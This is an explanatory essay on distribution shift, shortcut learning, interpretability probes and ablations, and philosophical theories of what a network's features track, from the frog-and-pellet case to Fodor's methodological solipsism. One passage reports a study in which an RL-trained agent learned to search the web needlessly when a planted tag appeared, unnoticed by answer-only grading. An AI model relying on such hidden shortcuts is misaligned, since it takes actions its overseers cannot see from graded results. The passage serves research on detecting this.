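# Predicting how a model behaves under distribution shift, and what its internal features track in the world

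## Shortcuts, features and distribution shift

An image classifier takes a photograph as input and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Suppose that engineers train one on photographs that people have labelled, and that most of the cows stand on green pasture while most of the camels stand in desert. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its labels agree with the human ones, but it doesn't specify how the network should reach that agreement. One easy way is to label green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel". A classifier that did this would do well on other photographs from the same collection but mislabel a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) offered this case as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and did not train such a network.

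In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found that the best recognition systems of the time performed excellently at the locations where their training pictures were taken and poorly at new ones. One figure shows such a system's output for three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the system returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one of the two beach photographs, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. For the other, the most specific animal label it returned was "mammal".

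### Three kinds of distribution shift

Here, a distribution is the source that examples come from. It determines the probability P(x, y) of each combination of an input x and a correct label y. Distribution shift is a change in distribution between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. Developers usually shuffle all their examples and set some aside as a test, so the test data are in-distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues object that data do not come shuffled in nature, and that mixing the examples destroys information about how the data vary between sources.

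Textbooks classify distribution shifts by which part of P(x, y) changes. The definitions and most of the examples here come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online deep learning textbook.

In covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), the input distribution P(x) changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs might later have to label cartoons, where the right label for a cat is still "cat".

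Label shift occurs when the distribution of labels, P(y), changes but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. In the standard example, medical diagnosis, a disease may become more common from one year to the next but still produce the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and label, so that the same input now has a different correct label. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that is right in one state can be wrong in another.

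Covariate shift and concept shift call for different remedies. The standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each training example by p(x)/q(x), where q is the training distribution and p the new one, and then retrain. This requires examples of the new inputs but not their labels. It works only if every kind of input in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the old one. If the training set could never have included a picture of a cow on sand, q(x) is zero for that picture and there is no training example to weight. Concept shift is harder to correct, and when it is abrupt, the only sensible option may be to collect new labels and train from scratch. No method works without some assumption about the shift. For example, if the pictures stayed the same but everyone started calling cats "dogs", nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

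Real shifts rarely involve only one type of change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, in which several parts of P(x, y) change together, as the most realistic category and the hardest to diagnose. The textbook chapter describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. The company was warned that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, and that real patients would not differ from healthy people in those ways.

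The cow on the beach is a case of covariate shift if we consider the whole photograph, because the picture is unusual but its correct label hasn't changed. If we consider only the background, it is concept shift, because sand used to go with "camel" and now goes with "cow". A classifier that uses only the background therefore faces the harder problem, while one that uses the animal's outline may have almost no difficulty. The same change in the world can harm one model much more than another, depending on what each relies on.

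### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this kind of failure in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as actual use. They also list earlier labels for the phenomenon, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect".

They explain the idea with a toy problem. A small network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the task and also does well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters move the shapes around, its performance drops to random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes appear and nothing useful about what they look like.

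Geirhos and colleagues use the toy to separate three sorts of rule, all of which give the right answers on the training set:

- An overfitting rule fits the training pictures and fails on new pictures from the same source. An ordinary held-out test catches it.
- A shortcut passes the held-out test as well, and fails when the source changes. Location is one such rule here. Counting white pixels is another, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
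- The intended rule, classification by shape, passes the held-out test and goes on working when the shapes move or change size.

An in-distribution test cannot show whether a network is using shape, location or pixel count, since all three rules score well on it. Only a test in which these features no longer occur together can distinguish them. If sizes are randomized, for example, the pixel-counting rule fails. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer. It is the rule that people had in mind, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. They also resist calling the result a failure to generalize, because the network applied its rule quite consistently to the new pictures, even though it was the wrong rule.

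More data does not reliably help, because a larger collection can contain the same coincidence many more times. The right kind of variety might help. Researchers use the word "environment" for a setting, such as one hospital or one country's photographs, that fixes how states of the world, the model's inputs and the correct answers are related. Comparing environments can expose a shortcut if its link to the label is stronger in some than in others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the link is equally strong in every environment, the data contain no sign that it is unstable.

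One documented case that Geirhos and colleagues collect is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict it reasonably well by identifying the hospital, using very little information about the lungs.

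One dataset tests whether a model can pick the correct line of argument. BERT, an early and widely used language model, could beat chance on it by detecting the word "not". When researchers removed the superficial correlations from the dataset, BERT's performance fell to chance.

Current language models can act as agents that decide when to search the web or run code, and a shortcut can affect that decision without changing the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a shortcut. They gave an agent a search tool and a Python interpreter, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Every factual question carried a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The tag had no bearing on whether a search was needed, but in training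 it always appeared with the kind of question where searching helps.

They then gave the trained agent mathematics problems with and without the tag. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems not used in training, the agent searched the web on 0.9% of the untagged problems and 40.1% of the tagged ones. An agent trained the same way but without the tags searched on 0.1% of the untagged problems and 1.5% of the tagged ones. The first agent's accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% without the tag to 83.0% with it, so grading only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

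In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues put code-like tags on the mathematics problems, and the agent did not start running Python on factual questions to any comparable extent. They connect this with competence. During training the agent had improved a great deal at the factual questions and hardly at all at the mathematics, and the shortcut formed only for the tool it had learned to use well. That may be right, but the wording of the tag also matters, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points. The researchers planted the tags in a training set of only 1,000 questions, so the study is good evidence that such shortcuts can form but weak evidence about how common they are in deployed agents.

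### Features, probes and ablations

Researchers found all the shortcuts above by changing the input and observing the output. The other approach is to examine the model's internals.

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these activations that varies with some property of the input. In the simplest case, it is a single number, the activation of one neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers in the mid-2010s examined the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some whose activity varied with quotation marks, brackets, or the length of the line. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a feature is more often a direction, meaning a weighted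 combination of many neurons.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as sentence length, from a model's activations. A researcher runs a few thousand sentences through a language model, records one layer's activations for each, and trains the probe to predict length from those activations alone. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the layer carries information about length. The model may not use that information, though, and Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from its mere presence. In the cow classifier, one probe might find "grass" and another "cow" in the same layer. Both could be accurate without showing which of the two produces the label.

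Testing whether a network's output depends on an internal component requires intervening on that component. An ablation does this by replacing the component's activation and observing how the output changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe the usual replacements, which are zeros, the component's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on some other input. They demonstrate the last of these on a network that classifies sounds. The network correctly classified a recording of rain. They then ran it on the same recording, but replaced the output of one early module with the output that module had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and its answer changed to match, which shows that the answer depends on that module's output.

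Suppose an auditor has used both tools on the cow classifier. A probe has found a direction that is high for the cows in the collection and low for the camels, and when the auditor flattens it, the network stops outputting "cow". These results don't establish that the direction tracks cows. Cows, grass and green pixels nearly always occur together in that collection, so a direction that varies with any one of them will look much the same as a direction that varies with another. They no longer occur together in the beach photograph, and the auditor wants to know which one the direction tracks before the classifier is run on such images. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift among the limitations of mechanistic methods in general.

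One response is to study the network's internals further, tracing how the direction arises from the pixels and what the later layers do with it. Anyone who has the complete network can compute its output for any given photograph. The other response is that a prediction about beaches also requires looking outside the network, to learn which property of the world the direction tracks. Roughly, a direction tracks a property if it varies with that property across the relevant range of situations, including those where the things that usually occur with the property are missing. Philosophers disagree about what more tracking requires. The dispute is over whether predicting a model's failures requires knowing what its features track, or whether a good enough description of its internals would be sufficient.

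## What it means for a feature to track something in the world

An auditor who claims that a direction in the cow classifier tracks cows could mean several things. Philosophers worked out the main options while debating what makes a state in an animal's brain about one thing in its surroundings and not another. Four of their answers apply to a network's features with little change. They differ on what would make the auditor's claim true and what would count as the direction misrepresenting something.

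### Four accounts of tracking

On the least demanding account, a direction tracks cows if it carries information about them, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) traces the idea to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state r carries the information that p if P(p | r) = 1, given suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that r make p more likely. Both standards concern probabilities, so the claim holds relative to some distribution, and a probe that successfully identifies cows in held-out pictures is good evidence for it. Both standards have trouble accounting for error. Under Dretske's, a direction that is sometimes high when there is no cow never carried the information that a cow was present, while under the looser one, occasional misses are part of the statistics and nothing marks them as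 mistakes.

Counterfactual covariation is a stronger claim, because it also covers pictures that nobody has taken. The direction covaries with cows across a stated range of situations if it would be high whenever there was a cow and low whenever there wasn't. The rough definition of tracking given earlier is a claim of this kind. Any mismatch inside the range makes the claim false, and mismatches outside it are irrelevant, so this account, too, can hardly describe a feature that tracks cows but sometimes errs.

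The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to explain how a concept can be misapplied by looking at how the connections between the concept and the things that trigger it depend on each other. Zebras trigger a person's concept of a zebra, and a cleverly painted mule sometimes does too. But the mule triggers it only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if painted mules didn't. The concept is therefore about zebras, and applying it to the mule is a mistake.

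Ruth Millikan and others explain tracking by a state's history, in a family of theories called teleosemantics. On this view, a state tracks a property if its function is to respond to that property, and it has that function if responding to the property explains why evolution or learning kept the state. Error is then easy to define, since a state can perform its function badly. Goldstein and Levinstein think training is enough like natural selection for this to apply to networks. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training updates are not, since both processes keep what works.

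Nicholas Shea's account, which Williams (2025) applies to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from structures rather than single states. In a rat's brain, each "place cell" is most active at one location, and cells for adjacent locations have strong connections, so the connections mirror the layout of the places, as a map does. In several models of route planning, the brain runs through this map to find the shortest way to a goal. In general, a structural correspondence pairs internal states with external things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things.

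Such correspondences are easy to find. Williams notes that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. A correspondence counts only if the system exploits it. This requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations and that the system's success at some task depend on how closely those relations match the external ones. Error is a mismatch between the internal and external relations. If someone walls up a passage, for example, the rat may plan a route that it can't take.

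Probes and ablations can test parts of these definitions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that an activation can pass both tests without having a standard of correctness. They think that standard requires a theory of what the activation is supposed to respond to, usually one based on its history.

### The frog and the pellet

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its pond these are nearly always flies. When an experimenter flicks a black pellet past the frog, it snaps at that too. The same brain state presumably precedes both kinds of snap. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if that state is about flies, but not if it is about flies or pellets.

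If a state is about whatever causes it, it can never be in error, because anything that sets it off counts as part of what it is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Millière and Buckner treat the capacity for error as what separates a representation from a mere effect.

The information account can't explain why the frog's state represents a fly rather than a fly or a pellet. If a state makes it certain that there is a fly, it also makes it certain that there is a fly or a pellet, because P(p or q | r) can never be lower than P(p | r). What the state represents on this account also depends on the frog's surroundings. In a laboratory where half of the small dark things are pellets, P(fly | r) drops from nearly 1 to 1/2, although nothing in the frog has changed. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Dretske responded by fixing what a state represents by the information it carried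 at the end of a learning period. If a pellet triggers the state later, that counts as an error. But the frog would also have snapped at a pellet during the learning period, so it seems odd that the content of its brain state should depend on whether anyone threw one then.

On the covariation account, the frog's state tracks small, dark, moving things, since those set it off both in the pond and in the laboratory, so the frog makes no error when it snaps at a pellet. Fodor's test doesn't obviously show that the state tracks flies instead, because whether pellets set it off doesn't seem to depend on whether flies do. A frog that had lost its sensitivity to small dark things would ignore both, and a frog in a world without flies would still snap at pellets.

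Philosophers have used natural selection to defend two answers about what the animal's internal state represents. Karen Neander, writing about toads, argued that it represents small, dark, moving objects. Evolution favoured toads with such states because they caught more flies, but the states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Shea uses a similar history to argue that the frog's task is to catch flies or food, so it fails when it catches a pellet. Small black flying things have mostly been flies, or at least nutritious, and that is why the habit of snapping at them lasted. Shea's account of exploited correspondence leads to the same answer, because he uses this history to decide what counts as success.

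Everyone in this dispute agrees that the frog will snap at the pellet. Someone who knew only that the frog's internal state was about flies would probably predict that it wouldn't, unless they also knew which things the frog mistakes for flies. Someone who took the state to be about a "small, dark, moving thing" would predict the snap without that extra knowledge. A label can therefore be correct by a respectable theory of content and still be a poor guide to behaviour.

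### Two properties that coincide in training

The cow classifier has the same problem as the frog. Let C stand for "there is a cow in the picture" and G for "there is grass in the picture". Suppose the two coincide in every training example. Then, over the training data, P(C | r) = P(G | r) for every internal state r. "Cow or grass" and "cow and grass" would fit the training data equally well.

When two properties nearly always occur together, it is almost as hard to tell which one a feature tracks as when they always do. In a dataset of 500 pictures of cows, 490 of them on grass, and 500 pictures of camels, all on sand, a direction that responds only to grass will agree with the label "cow" in 990 cases out of 1,000. An auditor could correctly report that the direction detects cows with 99% accuracy, and only the ten pictures of cows on sand would provide evidence that it doesn't track cows.

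On the covariation account, what the direction tracks is a matter of fact, whether or not anyone has checked. Activation along the direction is either high or low for a cow on sand, and either high or low for an empty field, and those two results distinguish all four candidates. The selection account gives two possible answers, as it did for the frog. Training kept the direction because it brought the network's output closer to the human labels, and people wrote "cow" because they saw a cow. On Shea's reading, that history favours "cow". On Neander's, a direction that responds to green has the function of responding to green, which happened to be a good way of matching the labels.

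The network's success in training depended exactly as much on matching cows as on matching grass, so an auditor can't determine from that success which correspondence the network exploited. Williams proposes to settle such cases by adjusting each correspondence independently of the other and seeing which adjustment affects success more. He concedes that this works only where the two structures are not in perfect correspondence.

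In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) rely more heavily on training history, and their example shows both the appeal and the difficulty of doing so. An imaginary bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and then every step of the calculation, but this doesn't answer her question. The training history helps more. The programmers had millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and they adjusted the network until its outputs approached those scores. With other data, the same program might have ended up rating people's political affiliation or taste in films.

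Cappelen and Dever conclude that factors outside an AI system should explain what its states are about. They think existing theories of this kind are too closely fitted to human beings, so they adapt them, beginning with Saul Kripke's idea that a word refers to a thing through a causal history leading back to it. SmartCredit's history leads back both to people's creditworthiness, which the assessors were trying to judge, and to the assessors' scores, which the network had to match. Suppose the assessors had marked down everyone from a certain district, including people who always repaid. A network that matched the scores perfectly would mark them down too, and we couldn't decide from the history alone whether that was an error about creditworthiness or a success at predicting assessors.

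### Proximal and distal properties

Grass and cows appear together in a scene, but it can also be unclear which link in the causal chain from the scene to the network a feature tracks. A proximal property belongs to the input, such as a patch of green pixels, while a distal property belongs to the thing in the world behind the input, such as grass. For the pneumonia classifier described earlier, the chain had at least three links: a mark on the scan, the hospital that put it there, and the disease that was more common at that hospital.

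Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a notation that keeps the links apart, in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). Let w be a state of the world and α the process of observation, such as taking a photograph. The network receives the input α(w), and its early layers turn that into activations f₁(α(w)). A simple function g, such as a probe, then reads a value m off the activations:

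m = g(f₁(α(w)))

This formula depends on the world only through α. If two states of the world produce the same photograph, every feature in the network has the same value for both, so no direction can distinguish a cow from a perfect cardboard copy. Whether a feature tracks a distal property therefore depends partly on the environment. If α changes, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, a feature can still track the same pattern of pixels perfectly but no longer track the disease.

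Features can track more than pixels. A feature might respond strongly to a cow from the side, a cow from behind, a cow at dusk and a cow in a cartoon. Those pictures share no simple pixel property, and "cow" is by far the shortest description of what they have in common. The more varied the inputs a feature responds to, the stronger the case for a distal label, which names something in the world rather than a property of the input.

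One of Li and colleagues' examples shows how easily a property of a text can be confused with a property of its writer. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activity closely predicted whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, but it was tested against sentiment labels from people who had only the text to go on. In a sarcastic or paid-for review, what the writer felt may differ from how the words read, and the experiment as Li and colleagues describe it doesn't show which of the two the neuron would track.

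### Text, the world behind it, or both

For a language model that learns only from text, the words are proximal and everything they describe is distal. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model tracks only the words. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It may well send sensible replies about coconuts, but Bender and Koller argue that it has no way of connecting the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

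Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection exists but is long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text causes activity in the model. They add that a barometer is informative about a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because falling pressure causes both. Williams sees a serious obstacle in the fact that people constantly write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. That seems right about nearby coconuts, but it is less damaging for lasting facts, such as the position of a city, which a great many sentences reflect.

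Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a model trained to predict words might need to represent the world to do this well. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the internal record of a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

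This is good evidence that a text-trained network can compute and use something that isn't written in its input. It is weaker evidence that such a network can track the world outside the text, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from the text, so the text and the board can't disagree. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar. Millière and Buckner add that later studies found a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules in the model instead of one consistent method of following the board.

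Geography is a better test, because sentences about cities can be wrong. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a language model. The model may have a map, or, in a rival explanation described by Williams, it may follow patterns in how people use place names that happen to match the map. Li and colleagues support the rival explanation with their finding that counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear picture of geography and social relations. A probe may therefore be finding something that was already in the data.

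We choose between the two by asking what the model exploits. Jack Merullo and colleagues provide evidence on the internal half of that question. They found that language models name capitals partly by adding a particular vector to the activations. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams offers a thought experiment about the external half. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained before the change will also go on answering "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it does as well as before if its task is to predict what people write.

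Williams determines a model's task from its training. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true. Further training on human ratings can reward accurate answers, so a model trained this way can have the task of getting facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) had already made a similar argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that for a model's internal vectors to connect to things in the world, the vectors must carry information about those things, however indirectly, and training must have selected them for carrying it. They think that training on human preferences can meet the second condition, and that cameras or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for the connection. A network that takes in pixels may still track only patterns of pixels, which is the worry about the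 cow classifier.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that this history connects a language model with the world only through the human raters. Training selects the model for adequate language, whereas evolution selected animals for feeding and fleeing. The objection is strongest where the raters are mistaken. If they all believe a falsehood, training favours the falsehood, and "true" and "convincing to raters" become another pair of properties that coincide nearly everywhere in training. Where the raters are right, an indirect connection may be good enough, since people also know about quarks and ancient cities mostly through what others have written. The objection also applies less to some newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later summary of their argument, point to robot models whose training ties images and movements to whether an action succeeds.

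*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different doubt, about what a connection with the world achieves if it isn't evidence that the model understands language. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary, made the related point that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and nobody credits those with meaning anything. Neither point matters much for forecasting. A thermostat understands nothing, but knowing whether its sensor tracks the temperature of the room or of the radiator beside it still helps to predict what it will do.

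Williams's proposed experiment would directly distinguish tracking the world from tracking text. In ordinary writing, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could push a model's activations towards the true pattern of capitals or towards the pattern of word use, and see which change helps the model more. The closest study he found, by Yida Chen and colleagues, tested true locations but not patterns of word use. Pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. The researchers also scored the answers against the facts, although both models had only learned to predict text.

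On present evidence, it is safest to say that such features track both the facts and what people write about them, as long as the two agree. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention that a model's features might track properties for which people have no concept. In that case, neither "capital city" nor "word that goes with Poland" would be quite the right description.

### What each account implies about situations not yet met

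Suppose the auditor now has to predict how the cow classifier will handle photographs from a beach. If the training collection contained no cows on sand, knowing that a direction carries information about cows in that collection doesn't help.

Knowing what training selected a feature for gives an auditor a standard. If training selected a direction because it responded to cows, then a low value for a cow on a beach is a failure, however the auditor interprets the direction. But the auditor can't tell from this whether the failure will happen, just as someone who knows what frogs evolved to eat can't tell whether a particular frog will swallow a pellet. At most, the auditor has some reason to expect the feature to perform well in conditions like those in which training shaped it.

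If a model relies on a correspondence between a feature and something in the world, it should do well where the correspondence holds and badly where it breaks down. For example, an auditor who knows that a model relies on patterns of word use can expect mistakes about a country whose capital has just moved. To make this prediction, the auditor also needs to know where the correspondence breaks down and what counts as success, and both facts come from outside the model.

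Only a claim of counterfactual covariation is by itself a forecast. If the direction varies with cows across a range that includes beaches, it will be high for the cow on the beach. It is hard to know that the range includes beaches without testing some beach photographs. Anyone with the network can run it on any photograph they have, but the network doesn't contain α, the process that determines which photographs a beach will produce and whether a cow was there when they were taken.

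## Fodor's case for explaining behavior from the inside

Jerry Fodor argued in 1980 that psychologists should explain what people do without mentioning how their thoughts relate to the world. He called this policy methodological solipsism in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. The policy allows narrow descriptions of a person's states, which mention nothing outside the person, and excludes wide descriptions, which mention how those states relate to other things. Fodor wasn't a solipsist in the usual sense of believing that only his own mind exists, and he accepted that thoughts are about things and that some are true. An auditor who adopted his policy would study the inside of the cow classifier and ignore whether its direction tracks cows or grass.

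### The girl next door

Fodor begins with how people ordinarily predict one another. Suppose someone says that John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. This could mean that John thinks of her as the girl next door, which philosophers call the opaque reading. It could also mean only that John wants to meet a certain girl who in fact lives next door. This transparent reading leaves open how John thinks of her, so he might believe that she lives in Latvia.

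The opaque reading lets us reasonably predict that John will probably say he wants to meet the girl next door and will probably call on his neighbor. The transparent reading supports almost no predictions, because John might believe the girl is in Latvia, and then he would have no reason to ring the bell next door. Fodor's other example is Oedipus, who wants to marry Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. He courts her while he thinks of her as Jocasta, but blinds himself once he thinks of her as his mother. She is the same woman throughout, so the change in his behavior must come from a change in how he represents her.

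This seems right about what people will try to do, but less clearly right about what they will achieve. If the girl moved out last week, John will still ring the bell, as we would expect from the opaque reading. But he won't meet her, which we couldn't have predicted from how he thinks of her.

Opaque readings aren't always narrow, either. Suppose Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill". We would normally say they believe different things, since one belief is about Sam and the other is about Misha, and one could be true while the other is false. But both are likely to act the same way, such as by going to bed. Fodor therefore wants a stricter way of sorting beliefs, which he calls "fully opaque", that counts Sam and Misha as being in the same mental state. He thinks we probably need both ways of sorting to capture all our intuitions, but that only the fully opaque one explains why the two men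 behave alike.

### The formality condition

Fodor's next premise, which he calls the formality condition, is that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, and not to their meaning, truth or what they refer to. A word processor that replaces "cat" with "dog" throughout a letter satisfies this condition, because the program only matches characters and would do the same if cats didn't exist. Fodor admits that he can't define "form" precisely, but roughly, a formal operation depends on the shapes of the things it operates on. Those things needn't be sentences, since he also counts rotating an image as formal. That makes the idea easier to apply to a neural network, whose activations don't look much like sentences.

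Fodor pictures the mind as a computer with a memory tape. The senses write information about the surroundings on the tape, and all later processing depends on what they have written. It makes no difference to that processing whether the senses are accurate or a demon is typing in falsehoods.

Fodor's main example is a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1971 to simulate a robot that handles blocks. There were no actual blocks, but Winograd had set up the program's memory to contain the data it would have had if there were blocks to perceive and move. The program could arrange the simulated blocks on request, report where they were, remember where they had been, make simple plans and discuss all this in something close to English. Fodor describes it as a computer that dreams it is a robot. He comments that all its beliefs were false and that this made no difference to how it ran.

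The condition excludes a good deal from psychology. A person can know only what is true, so Fodor accepts that there can be no psychology of knowledge in the strict sense. The same goes for seeing, because nobody can see what isn't there. The condition also implies that two of a person's beliefs can differ in content only if the representations behind them differ in form. Fodor uses this to explain how content can seem to affect behavior. Oedipus's thoughts about "Jocasta" and about "my mother" have different effects because they involve different internal symbols, even though both stand for the same woman.

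Fodor supports the condition by comparing the instructions "do this if P is the case" and "do this if you believe that P is the case". They differ because if P is false but you believe it, you obey the second by acting and the first by not acting. Yet you would try to follow both in the same way, because once you have done all you can to find out whether P is true, you have only your belief to go on. Fodor calls this argument a sketch, and it shows only that a person can't act on the truth except through a belief.

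For a neural network, the premise hardly needs this argument, because the later layers receive only the activations from the earlier ones.

On Fodor's view, the computational relations among thoughts determine which thoughts they are. Maloney (1985), in *Methodological Solipsism Reconsidered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, objects that meaning helps to fix an important subset of those relations, so a computational psychologist who leaves out meaning can't say when two thoughts are the same. This objection matters more for sorting states into kinds than for calculating what a system will do. We can identify a network's activations by their numerical values and compute the output without mentioning meaning. But an auditor who wants a description shorter than a list of all those values has to group activations, and may need to know what they stand for to choose the groups.

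### Twin Earth

The phrase "methodological solipsism" comes from Hilary Putnam, who was criticizing the policy. He also distinguished narrow from wide psychological states. A state is narrow if attributing it to someone doesn't presuppose that anything else exists. Jealousy is wide, because a jealous person has to be jealous of somebody.

Putnam's best-known argument (1975) is that the reference of a person's words is also wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the standard version, in which a planet called Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. The year is 1750, so nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar, a man on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. (The human body is mostly water, so the duplicate can't be quite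 exact, but Putnam's other examples, such as aluminum and molybdenum, avoid this problem.) Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his twin's refers to XYZ. The two men are the same inside, so what is inside them can't determine what they refer to. Other philosophers extended the argument from words to beliefs. Oscar believes that water is wet, but his twin has never encountered water and has no beliefs about it.

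Tyler Burge made a similar argument about a person's community in *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979). A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. If he had grown up with exactly the same internal history in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh, he would have had a different belief, and it might have been true.

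Some internalists, who hold that all content depends only on what is inside a person, reject both cases. Gabriel Segal doubts that someone who expects to find arthritis in a thigh has the concept of arthritis. He also points out that people reason with and act on concepts such as ghost and phlogiston, which refer to nothing. The content of these concepts can't come from the person's surroundings, and the behavior seems no harder to explain. Fodor was willing to grant Putnam's verdict about water. He thought it showed why psychologists should stick to narrow states, the ones his fully opaque descriptions pick out.

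### Why a science of mind and world would have to wait

The argument so far allows some psychologists to study how representations cause behavior and others to study how representations relate to the things they represent. Fodor calls the second project naturalistic psychology. He agrees that it is possible in principle, since people think about things in the world and must do so because of some relation to them. But he sees no practical hope of making a science of that relation.

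Fodor argues that a science of how thoughts relate to their objects would need laws. One such law might be that a person's thought is about salt whenever the person bears a certain relation to a certain substance. To state it, psychologists would have to describe the substance in terms that occur in laws of nature. "What Granny likes with her herring" picks out salt but doesn't occur in any such law. Fodor thinks the everyday word "salt" is no better, and that psychologists would need a term like "NaCl", which only chemists could have provided. Because people can think about anything, psychologists would need such a description of everything, so they would have to wait until all the other sciences were complete.

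An earlier version of Fodor's argument relies on Putnam's analysis of water. If a thought is about water only when it is about H₂O, then chemists have to tell us what the thought is about. Fodor realizes that a reader could resist this by calling XYZ a second kind of water. The salt version avoids that reply because it depends only on what a law requires. Fodor also credits the linguist Leonard Bloomfield with a similar argument from 1933. Bloomfield thought we could define "salt" accurately because we knew its chemistry, but had no precise way to define "love" or "hate".

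Psychologists who studied learning used an easier method. They described the stimulus by the response it produced, so they could report that pencils are the stimulus that controls the word "pencil". Fodor dismisses this as a solemn way of repeating that "pencil" refers to pencils. Describing pencils in the vocabulary of physics would be a surprising result, but he doubts that anyone will manage it in the next three hundred years.

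This is the weakest premise in the paper. People often establish what something responds to without laws of this kind, though a complete science of reference may require them. Researchers found that the pneumonia classifier had learned to recognize hospitals, and "hospital" is no more a term of physics than "pencil" is. Their finding isn't a law, because it applies to one classifier and a limited set of hospitals, but it explained why the classifier did badly on scans from elsewhere.

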